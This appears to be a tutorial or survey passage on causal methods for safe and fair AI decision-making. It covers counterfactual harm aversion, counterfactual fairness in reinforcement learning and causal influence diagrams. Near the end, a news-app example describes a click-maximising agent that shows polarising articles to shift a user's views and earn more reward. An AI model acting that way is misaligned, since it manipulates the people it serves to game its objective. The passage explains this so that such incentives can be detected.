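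### Which assumptions can data test?

The assumption of no hidden confounding is that the records include every influence on past actions, except chance influences that affect nothing else. An agent that chooses its actions from what it observes satisfies this assumption by design, as Bareinboim and colleagues show. For other people's records, data from the same source cannot confirm the assumption, but a randomised trial can refute it if the results differ from predictions based on the records.

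A causal graph is partly testable, because its missing arrows imply that some variables are independent once others are known. In the rating example, the speed setting should not help predict the rating once the delivery time and noise level are known. If deliveries on the fast setting still get lower ratings than others with the same delivery time and noise level, the graph lacks an arrow or a common cause. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since several graphs can imply the same independences.

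With a simulator, a designer can save the random numbers from a run, change one action and run it again. The answer is exact for the simulator. Real trials can check the averages it predicts, but not whether it correctly pairs the outcome of the original action with the outcome of the new one. For example, if U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the new action could succeed when U is below 0.6 or when U is at least 0.4. Either rule gives a 60% success rate, so trials of the new action can't distinguish them, although they can give different answers for the same run.

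The remaining option is to assume a link between the potential outcomes. One common assumption is that the new action never turns a success into a failure, which makes h zero. Data refute this if the new action does worse than the default in any recognisable type of case, as it did in the example with two types. Even if it does at least as well in every measured type, it may still harm some people within each type. Data can refute independence in a similar way, but they cannot confirm either assumption. A designer who won't assume any link can still use the range, which in the example means allowing for harm in up to 40% of cases.

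## How can an agent avoid leaving people worse off than they would have been?

Two treatments can have the same survival rate but kill different numbers of patients who would have lived untreated. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. So 80% of patients survive under either treatment. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, while treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own. If the allergy is unrelated to natural recovery, these people make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients.

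An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the two treatments. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and an agent needs a definition of harm to share that preference.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, such as no treatment. If action a led to outcome y, its harm is

h(a, y) = E[ max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)) | a, y ],

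where U is the person's utility and y\* is the outcome that the default action would have produced in the same case. The average is over the values of y\* that the causal model still allows, given a and y. To predict harm before acting, the agent also averages over y. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

The gain in average utility over the default action equals the average benefit minus the average harm. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, both treatments gain 0.3 over no treatment. For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises average utility will therefore accept one unit of harm for one unit of benefit. The harm-averse objective is

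E[U] − λE[h],

under which each unit of harm must bring 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. With a small penalty it enlarges the investment, and with a large one it cancels, because it counts the market's fluctuations against the trade even though they would have occurred anyway. A harm-averse assistant that measures harm against a default of leaving the investment alone counts no harm for the trade. But it makes the trade only if λ, its weight on harm, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the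 investment by 20, because the extra $1,900 of average return outweighs λ times the expected harm of about $158.

### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Most machine learning objectives are averages of a score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call these objectives factual. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an average utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, some change in the environment makes a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem applies only when there is a default action and at least two others, and when no action's worst outcome is as good as another's best.

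The proof uses environments with the same outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Suppose treatments A and B each save 80% of patients. In one environment, everyone who dies after A would have died anyway, while B kills some people who would have lived. In the other, A and B swap roles. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both environments, so in one of them a harmful treatment is best or tied for best.

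An agent with the harm-averse objective is guaranteed to avoid strictly harmful actions only if its causal model is correct. Richens and colleagues assume the model is correct, although ordinary trials cannot distinguish the two environments. The theorem also proves that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely.

### A less harmful drug dose

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on choosing a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from several randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose. The default was to give no drug.

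The dose with the highest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near that maximum, small gains in average improvement came with large increases in harm. A dose with half the expected harm had only 0.2% less average improvement, and one with 90% less harm had 2% less.

These percentages refer to a very small expected harm. With the model's published parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on a symptom scale and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, which is why λ had to be so large to change the dose. The calculation also assumes that a patient's random fluctuations would be the same at every dose, so they cancel out and never count as harm. Ordinary trials cannot test this assumption either.

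### Which default is the right one?

Whether an action was harmful can depend on the default it is compared with. If a doctor ignores guidelines that call for treatment 1 and the patient dies, the natural comparison is with treatment 1. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural comparison is with no treatment. In an appendix, *Counterfactual harm* treats the default as part of the question, much as researchers running a drug trial must specify what they are comparing the drug with.

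Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person's utility ends up below the default level;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default level reflects what the person could expect. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a large part of a waiter's income, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

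Beckers and colleagues also use a broader notion of cause. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so a simple comparison shows no harm. Their test allows other facts to be held fixed, including that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only the effects along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom.

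In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the amount of harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is the person's actual utility, d is the default level, and u′ is the utility of the better outcome in the causal comparison. If several comparisons are possible, the largest result counts. For the two treatments, they set the default level at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 then harms all of the 20% whom it kills. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Richens and colleagues' figures were 10% and 0%.

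Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who never treats anyone does no harm. This is a serious problem for an agent that only minimises harm, but the harm-averse objective also counts survival. If treatment 2 were the only one available, it would score 0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent would refuse to treat only if λ were above 3.

Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A soldier is drowning within range of two snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The test of Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, although he could not have saved him. Richens and colleagues also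 argue that people usually describe a less effective medicine as less beneficial, not as harmful. A practical objection is that the test of Beckers and colleagues requires searching through all alternative actions and all sets of facts one might hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small enough for this search.

Beckers and colleagues point out a similar dispute in precision medicine. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl would give more weight to the chance of harm than to the chance of benefit, which amounts to choosing a λ above zero with non-treatment as the default.

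Neither side offers a general method for choosing the default, and disagreements about it can be hard to settle. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, but its safety standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. He is better off than if the car had done nothing, but he says that with a warning he could have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. If he is right, he is worse off than if the car had warned him.

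### Penalising only avoidable violations

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) brought counterfactual harm into constrained reinforcement learning. Ordinary constraints penalise an agent even for violations it could not prevent. If a vehicle starts a run too fast and too close to a wall, it will crash whatever it does. When such starts are common enough, no policy can meet the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier on violations grows without bound and destabilises learning. Researchers often avoid this by starting every training run in a safe state, but the agent then gets little practice near danger.

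Vaskov and colleagues compare the agent with a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible. Let G be the agent's worst discounted violation from now on, and G₀ the worst violation if the default policy had taken over now under the same noise, for example on an equally slippery road. Negative values mean that the vehicle stays safe. The harm is

H = E[ max(0, G − max(0, G₀)) ],

and the constraint requires it to be zero throughout the run. The default policy always meets this constraint, so the problem always has a solution. Because G and G₀ cover the whole future, the agent also pays for driving into a position from which a crash is unavoidable.

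Comparing a policy with the default under the same noise matters, because a policy can cause harm even when its average outcome is no worse. Suppose half of all roads are icy, and the default policy, braking, leads to a collision of severity 4 on ice and none on dry roads. A policy that collides with severity 4 only on dry roads has the same average severity, 2, so a limit based on the default's average would accept it. But its average harm is also 2, because braking would have avoided every one of its collisions.

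The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for 24 steps in thousands of simulated environments and record the noise.
2. Return to each visited state and replay the noise for a few steps with the default policy in control. A learned value function estimates what would happen after that.
3. Calculate how much worse the agent's violations were than the default policy's.
4. Update the policy with PPO, using the reward minus the multiplier times the harm, and adjust the multiplier.

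Vaskov and colleagues tested this on two simulated vehicles. A rover had to drive through a U-shaped corridor with unpredictable friction, and its default policy braked and steered towards the middle. A truck had to park a trailer whose wheelbase it could not observe, and its default policy braked without turning the wheel. The default policies could not avoid a violation from about half of the rover's starting positions and 22% of the truck's.

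In the table, success is the share of runs that safely reached the goal, counting only starts from which the default policy would have stayed safe. Harm is the share of all runs in which the agent did worse than the default policy. The standard method limits the chance of a violation and trains only from safe starts.

| Constraint | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Parking: success | Parking: harm |
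|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chance constraint | 96% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Amount of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

The best harm constraint beat the standard one in both tasks, but a different one was best in each. Limiting the probability of harm worked less well for parking because zero harm sometimes required exactly the maximum braking force, which a policy that samples its actions at random rarely produces. No agent fully met the zero-harm requirement.

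The extra simulation and value functions lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck. Vaskov and colleagues had a simulator whose noise they could record and replay, which a robot learning on real roads would not have. They also designed both default policies by hand. A poor default weakens the constraint. As in Bob's complaint about his car, the agent receives no penalty for a crash that braking would not have prevented, even if swerving would have.

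### Penalising the share of people harmed

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, May 2026) proposes a method that learns from past records, without a simulator. Its opening example has four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate from 50% to 25%.

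Medication is the reference action here, so by definition it harms nobody. But surgery has the higher total at the second step, so at least one patient is worse off with medication than with surgery. The harm rate does not count that loss. Beckers and colleagues raised the same objection to using no treatment as the default.

For a patient in state x, the harm rate of action a is the probability that it leads to a worse immediate outcome than the reference action a′:

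HR(x, a) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x ).

The agent then maximises the discounted sum of Y − β · HR, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm first estimates the harm rate for every recorded state and action and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. It then runs fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that repeatedly fits action values to a fixed set of data.

The second stage involves no counterfactuals. The harm rate depends only on the state and the action, so after the first stage it is one more term in an ordinary summed reward. The causal model affects only this reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. Vaskov and colleagues likewise used PPO. Using a summed reward is compatible with the theorem about factual objectives, because the harm term has to be recalculated whenever the environment changes.

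Li and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy's value can fall short of the best possible value by the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the error in the estimated harm rates, the second shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, and the third shrinks by a factor of γ with each round of fitting. If the best action is clearly best in most states, the learned policy's harm also approaches that of the optimal policy. With a small β, the optimal policy may still harm many people, so this result does not cap the harm itself.

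They first tested the method on simulated data from 1,000 individuals over 20 steps, with two actions and linear equations.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.30 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.26 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.55 | 0.134 |

A small penalty reduced harm by 44% and lowered the outcome by less than 2%. Raising the penalty β from 0.5 to 0.9 did not reduce harm further and lowered the outcome below that of random actions. In a non-linear version, a penalty of 0.9 cut harm from 0.096 to 0.035 and lowered the outcome from 3.78 to 3.38.

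The simulations leave out the hardest case, in which an action helps most people in a given state but harms a few. Li and colleagues assumed that both actions have the same random noise, which in these equations makes harm either certain or impossible in each state.

### The correlation that data cannot reveal

To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume that a person's outcomes under the two actions are jointly normal, which gives

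HR = Φ( −m / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the average gain over the reference action, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and ρ is their correlation. We can estimate every parameter in this formula from data except ρ, because nobody receives both actions at once.

Suppose the average gain is 1 and both variances are 1. The harm rate is 24% if the outcomes are uncorrelated and about 1% if their correlation is 0.9. With β = 5, the penalties are 1.2 and 0.06, so for a single decision the agent would reject the new action in the first case and choose it in the second. More data would not help it decide, and neither would the error bound, which assumes that the estimated harm rates are close to the true ones.

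Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying several correlations, as they did with HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. The agent could choose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The ranges in the table cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| No penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
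| β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12.2% to 13.0% |
| β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 6.5% to 7.7% |

With Li and colleagues' method, the outcome was 6% to 12% lower at β = 3 and 16% to 19% lower at β = 7, although they conclude that the method makes treatment much safer without compromising its effectiveness. Their estimates also don't account for how a new policy would change patients' health in later months, because they reweight each month's record separately.

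The test of different correlations is also incomplete. The policy with no penalty has a harm rate of exactly 26.8% at all three correlations, although the formula would normally give a different rate for each. The estimated benefit of the penalty looks stable partly because this baseline stays the same.

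## How can causal reasoning detect and limit discrimination over time?

Suppose a firm interviews job applicants and hires everyone who scores above 50 out of 100. Men's and women's scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the firm hires half of each group. But the interviewers reward assertiveness in men and penalise it in women. An applicant who is more assertive than 70% of people scores 70 as a man and 30 as a woman. Almost every applicant would have got the opposite decision if their sex had been different. If the interviewers rewarded assertiveness in everyone, the firm would still hire half of each group, but no applicant's result would depend on their sex.

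### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision counterfactually fair if the person would have had the same chance of it with a different value of a protected trait, such as sex or race. For a trait Z, other recorded facts X and a decision D, the condition is

P(D_z′ = d | X = x, Z = z) = P(D_z = d | X = x, Z = z)

for every decision d and every other value z′ of the trait. D_z′ is the decision that would have followed if the trait had been z′. Working it out takes the same three steps as for the robot's fall, with the trait in place of the route.

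Leaving the protected trait out of the decision does not guarantee fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to that group. The insurer can recover a member's aggressiveness by subtracting 2 from their liking for red, so it needs to know who belongs to the group to set a fair price.

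A simple way to meet the condition is to use only facts that the trait does not affect, but this can rule out accurate information. If prejudiced employers reject some people, who then default on their loans, even a perfect forecast of default would be an unfair basis for lending.

*A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (2022) also describes a weaker version based only on group averages. It requires that women's acceptance rate would be the same if they had been men. The biased interviews pass this test because the women's acceptance rate would be 50% either way.

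*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the individual definition adds little. It shows that a counterfactually fair algorithm also gives groups equal decision rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair. On several data sets, two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) replies that a rule with equal rates can still be unfair, because several causal models may fit the same data and the rule may be fair in one but not in another. The two kinds of interviewer illustrate this. But the reply also means that data on scores and decisions cannot establish counterfactual fairness without further assumptions.

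### Removing only the unfair effects

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the trait, including effects that may be acceptable. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) let people choose which causal paths count as unfair. In their child-welfare example, hotline staff decide whether to send a caseworker to a family. A direct effect of race on this decision is clearly unfair. An effect that passes through a history of drug treatment may be acceptable if that history helps predict abuse.

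Suppose staff visit the following shares of families:

| | No drug history | Drug history | Share with a drug history | All families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 60% | 25% | 30% |

If staff treated group 2 like group 1, they would visit 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50% of its families. The direct effect therefore accounts for 20 points of the 30-point gap, and differences in drug history account for the other 10.

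The method has four steps:

1. Choose the unfair paths from the trait to decisions and outcomes.
2. Estimate the effects along those paths from past records.
3. Find the probability distribution closest to the data in which these effects are zero or within a set tolerance. Nabi and colleagues call this a "fair world".
4. Find the best policy in the fair world, for example with Q-learning.

New families still come from the real world, so the policy ignores their actual race and drug history and averages over the values they might have had in the fair world. This discards drug history even though the designers had decided its influence was acceptable.

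Nabi and colleagues state that the unfair effects stay at zero in the fair world under any policy. This can't be true in general, because visiting every family in group 1 and none in group 2 has a direct effect of 100 points in any world. Their own policies avoid this by ignoring race. But a new policy that ignores race can still change the effect of race on outcomes, for instance if visits lead to children being taken away more often in one group.

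In a simulation with two decisions and 5,000 people, the policy that generated the data had an average outcome of 4.82. The best unrestricted policy raised the average to 7.22, and the best fair policy raised it to 6.10, just over half as large an improvement.

Nabi and colleagues also applied the method to records of 5,278 US defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They treated the 28.9% with scores of 7 or more out of 10 as jailed before trial, and allowed race to affect decisions only through prior convictions. The records contain no measure of how good a decision was, so they made one up, with a parameter θ for how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to jail someone. At low θ, neither the fair nor the unrestricted policy jailed anyone. For θ between 2 and 3, the two policies jailed different shares of defendants, both below 28.9%. By the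 researchers' measure, the fair policy did almost as well as the unrestricted one around θ = 2.5 but much worse around θ = 3, so the size of the gap depended on the value they assumed for θ.

### Correcting the records before learning

In a longer process, a person's trait can affect their current state directly and through every earlier state. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of each decision to be the same as it would have been if the person's trait had been different but their past treatment had been the same. Past treatment is held fixed because nobody can undo it. A stricter version would also correct for earlier unfair decisions, but it would lower the return.

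Their application is PowerED, a trial that used reinforcement learning to prevent opioid misuse. Each week, the agent assigned every patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or 20 minutes with a counsellor. It relied on reported pain, and earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. An agent could therefore assign them too little time with counsellors even without knowing their ethnicity.

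The method estimates what each patient would have reported under every value of the trait. Suppose first-week pain averages 6 in group 1 and 4 in group 2. A patient in group 2 who reports 5 is 1 above the group's average, so the method estimates that the same patient would have reported 7 in group 1. The agent receives both numbers, (7, 5), and treats this patient the same as a patient in group 1 who reports 7, because that patient has the same pair.

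In later weeks, the estimate builds on the previous one:

ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − m(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + m(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′),

where m is the average next state that a model predicts from the last state, action and trait. Suppose this model predicts half the previous pain plus 3 in group 1, and half the previous pain plus 2 in group 2. The patient's expected pain is then 4.5. If the patient reports 4, which is 0.5 lower, the estimate for group 1 is 6.5 − 0.5 = 6, and the new pair is (6, 4). The method adjusts rewards in a similar way and averages them over the values of the trait. Any algorithm that learns from fixed records can then use the corrected data.

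Wang and colleagues prove that, if the process does not change over time, the best policy based on these estimates needs only the latest set of them. They also bound the lost return and the remaining unfairness. Both bounds shrink as the data grow, provided the errors in the estimates shrink too. The estimates rely on four assumptions:

- there is no hidden confounding;
- the next state depends only on the current state, the action and the trait;
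- the recorded history determines the noise;
- the noise is additive, so a patient who is 1 above average would be 1 above average in the other group too.

The trial has no hidden confounding, because its agent used only recorded information. The additivity assumption is the most restrictive.

### Keeping ranks instead of distances

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) replaced additivity with a weaker assumption, that each state variable and the reward increase with a single noise term of their own, whatever the value of the trait. A patient then has the same rank in both groups among people with the same history. Suppose pain is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in group 1, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in group 2. A patient in group 2 who reports 5 is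 at the 84th percentile, which corresponds to 8 in group 1. Additivity would give 7, because it adds only the difference in means.

Both teams analysed 12 weeks of records from 207 PowerED patients. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would change if the patient's trait were different.

| Analysis and method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, uses the trait | 44% | 39% | 61% | 59% |
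| 2025, leaves it out | 10% | 21% | 8% | 10% |
| 2025, additive correction | 6% | 16% | 7% | 8% |
| 2026, uses the trait | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| 2026, leaves it out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| 2026, additive correction | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| 2026, rank correction | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving the trait out. The rank correction helped further for education, ethnicity and age, but for sex it did slightly worse than leaving the trait out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little to do with reported pain, in which case the correction mainly adds estimation error. They used their own method to estimate the counterfactual decisions in the table, which may favour that method.

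The trial provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces return, because every method in the 2025 analysis had an estimated return between 56.5 and 57.3, including one that picked calls at random. In a simulation without additive noise, the rank correction was fairer than every method except random choice, but it had a lower return than policies that used the uncorrected states.

Neither correction would detect the bias in the interviews. Men's and women's scores have the same distribution, so both methods would estimate that changing a person's sex leaves their score unchanged. The assumption about ranks fails in these interviews because assertiveness raises men's scores and lowers women's.

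### When ignoring a trait keeps groups unequal

Fair decisions do not necessarily make groups more equal. Suppose members of one group lose 10 points of credit score a year for reasons outside a bank's control, such as lower pay for the same work, and a loan raises the borrower's score by 20 points on average. To stop the gap from growing, the percentage of that group who get loans each year has to be 50 points higher than in the other group. If the bank may not consider group membership, it can do this only by favouring a trait common in that group, such as a low score, and borrowers with that trait may be more likely to default.

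Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, explain this conflict with causal paths. A trait affects later credit scores both through the bank's decisions and along paths that bypass them. The bank controls only its decisions, so it can equalise scores only if the trait's effects through those decisions cancel out its other effects. A ban on direct use of the trait limits how far the bank can do this. Such a ban has legal force in some areas. Hu and colleagues mention the US Supreme Court's ruling against considering race in university admissions.

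Their method minimises a weighted sum of three quantities: the distance between the groups' distributions of features at a chosen future time, the prediction error, and the direct effect of the trait on decisions. The weights set the trade-off among the three. Their work does not establish when full equality is achievable.

Other papers set different long-term goals. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022) traces a trait's effect on decisions over time along chosen causal paths. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes Tier Balancing, a goal that requires equality in the hidden causes that carry the influence of today's decisions into future data. This goal is impossible in some cases.

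### Equal gains in qualifications

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure how much a policy improves people's qualifications, such as their credit scores. Let V(s) be the expected total gain if everyone belonged to group s. Qualification gain parity requires

C = V(advantaged) − V(disadvantaged) = 0.

To find the sources of a gap, they compare the actual policy with two imaginary ones. One never lends. The other is a hybrid, in which people move between states as they do under the actual policy, but each step's gain is what they would have had without a loan at that step. Each group's gain then splits into three parts:

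V = (V − V_hybrid) + (V_hybrid − V_never) + V_never

These are the direct effect of the decisions, their delayed effect, and what Lear and Zhang call the spurious effect. Suppose that without a loan, people with low scores gain 1 point a year and people with high scores gain 3. A person with a low score gets a loan in the first year and gains 5 points, which makes the score high. They get no loan in the second year, so they gain 3 more, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8. The total would be 1 + 3 = 4 under the hybrid and 1 + 1 = 2 with no loan in either year. So the direct effect is 8 − 4 = 4, the delayed effect is 4 − 2 = 2, and the spurious effect is the remaining 2.

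The word "spurious" is misleading. If employers pay one group less and its credit scores fall as a result, the fall is a real effect of the trait, although the bank did not cause it.

Learning uses PPO with penalties. Each update estimates C from separate samples of the two groups and maximises

profit − β₁ × (change in policy) − β₂C² − β₃Λ.

The last term is optional and concerns benefit fairness, which requires people who would gain equally from a loan to have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Λ grows when their chances differ. If the two groups also have the same distribution of potential gains, benefit fairness makes the direct part of the gap zero. Otherwise, benefit fairness can conflict with the aim of removing the direct part.

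The penalty on C² discourages a gap but does not set a limit. If each unit of gap adds 4 to profit and β₂ is 10, the best policy maximises 4C − 10C² and leaves a gap of 0.2.

Lear and Zhang tested the method on a simulated bank in three settings. Two used different repayment rates based on real loan data. In the third, both groups started with the same scores, but one group's scores were more likely to fall for reasons unrelated to loans. In all three settings, the method left smaller gaps between the groups' gains than ordinary PPO and two other fair methods did, which is expected because only this method was trained to reduce that gap. Without the benefit-fairness term, its profits were fairly competitive. Adding the term tended to reduce profit, but it also reduced the gap further in the first setting. Training changed the direct effect more than the delayed one, even though the method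 was motivated by long-run consequences.

The results also depend on how one measures a gain. The experiments used the change in the cube of the score, so a move from level 6 to 7 counts about 18 times as much as a move from 1 to 2. Because equal gains can leave an initial gap in place, Lear and Zhang extended the measure to include starting differences. The trained policies brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the other methods did.

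### Limiting gaps in outcomes

Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, ask what the available actions can do about unequal outcomes, without imagining that anyone's trait had been different. They split the average outcome of action a for group s and other facts x into

f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x).

The moderation-breaking constraint limits the difference between groups in g, the part of an action's effect that depends on the group. It leaves out f, which no action can change, and h, which is the same for both groups. On data about New York schools and a programme for premature infants, the constrained policy directed more funding or care to the disadvantaged group. Average outcomes were lower than without the constraint but higher than under the historical policy.

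The split between g and h is not unique, which is a serious problem. Suppose funding a raises results by 10a in group 1 and 5a in group 2. If h is 5a, then g is 5a in group 1 and 0 in group 2, so equalising g means giving group 1 nothing. If h is 10a, then g is 0 in group 1 and −5a in group 2, so equalising g means giving group 2 nothing. Gultchin and colleagues acknowledge that g could absorb the other terms and suggest extra regularisation, but they did not see such absorption in their experiments.

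Gultchin and colleagues' equal-benefit constraint requires improvements over the old policy to have the same distribution in each group. This preserves existing gaps, which may be reasonable when the available actions cannot close them. Nobody experiences both policies, so they assume normal distributions and compute bounds over every possible correlation between the two outcomes. In the school data, the constraint hardly changed average results, but one group made up only 7% of a small data set.

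### Can a trait have a causal effect?

Anyone asking what would have happened if a person had been of another race must specify what else would have changed. The person might have had different parents, schools and neighbours, or only a different name on an application. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that counterfactual fairness requires choosing which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Different choices can lead to different conclusions about whether the same decision was fair.

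Kusner and colleagues address part of this by extending protection to a trait's own causes. If race is protected, for example, the mother's race should be too. Asking only whether a perceived trait affects a decision also avoids much of the difficulty. Sending employers identical applications under different names can answer that question, although it can't show how the trait affected the applicant's education. Gultchin and colleagues' constraints intervene only on actions, which avoids the problem altogether but makes it impossible to tell whether the trait caused a gap or is merely associated with it.

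### Who decides which paths are unfair?

*The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines indirect discrimination as an effect that passes through attributes a decision-maker cannot legally justify using. The law therefore determines which causal paths count as discriminatory, but using a lawful attribute can still discriminate. Kusner and colleagues describe neighbourhoods where arrest rates are high because there are more police, not because residents break the law more often. If the same is true of the COMPAS records, prior convictions partly reflect how heavily an area is policed. A policy that treats the path through convictions as fair would then pass the fairness test while still penalising people for where they live.

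Data cannot settle such disputes, because separating the effect of a person's conduct from the effect of policing would require records of undetected crimes. Nabi and colleagues therefore want policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists and the public to help choose the paths for each application. Defenders of causal methods can reply that a policy learned without a causal graph would use the same convictions, with the same bias. With a graph, critics can at least see that the designers treated convictions as acceptable, and can compute how the policy would change if the designers had not.

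## How can an agent be trained not to earn reward through certain effects?

Suppose a news app shows a user one article a day for two days and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The user clicks on a balanced article 60% of the time and on a polarising one 40%. But a polarising article on the first day hardens the user's views, which raises the chance of a click on a second one to 90%. Two balanced articles get an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks, and two polarising ones get 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. An agent that maximises clicks will therefore show the polarising articles and change what the user likes.

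The designer could penalise polarising articles, but a general solution of this kind would require a list of the opinions people ought to have. The designer could instead let the agent earn clicks by matching the user's opinions but not by changing them. This requires a causal model, because a click gives the same reward however the agent obtained it.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes an agent's choices and goals. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes its three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are the quantities whose sum it maximises, and chance nodes are everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

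In the news app's diagram, the first article affects clicks directly and also through the user's later opinions:

article → clicks

article → later opinions → clicks

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is a different action d that would change expected utility if X alone responded to it and everything else still responded to the action the agent took. In the example, the optimal policy starts with a polarising article and averages 1.3 clicks. If the user's opinions stayed as they would have been after a balanced article, the average would fall to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so the agent has a control incentive on opinions.

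Everitt and colleagues prove that checking for this kind of incentive requires no numbers. In a graph with a single decision, a control incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. Different original opinions might also have brought more clicks, but the app cannot change them, so they are not on such a path.

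The test shows only that an incentive is possible. If hardened views raised the chance of a click to just 60%, the graph would be the same but the agent would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

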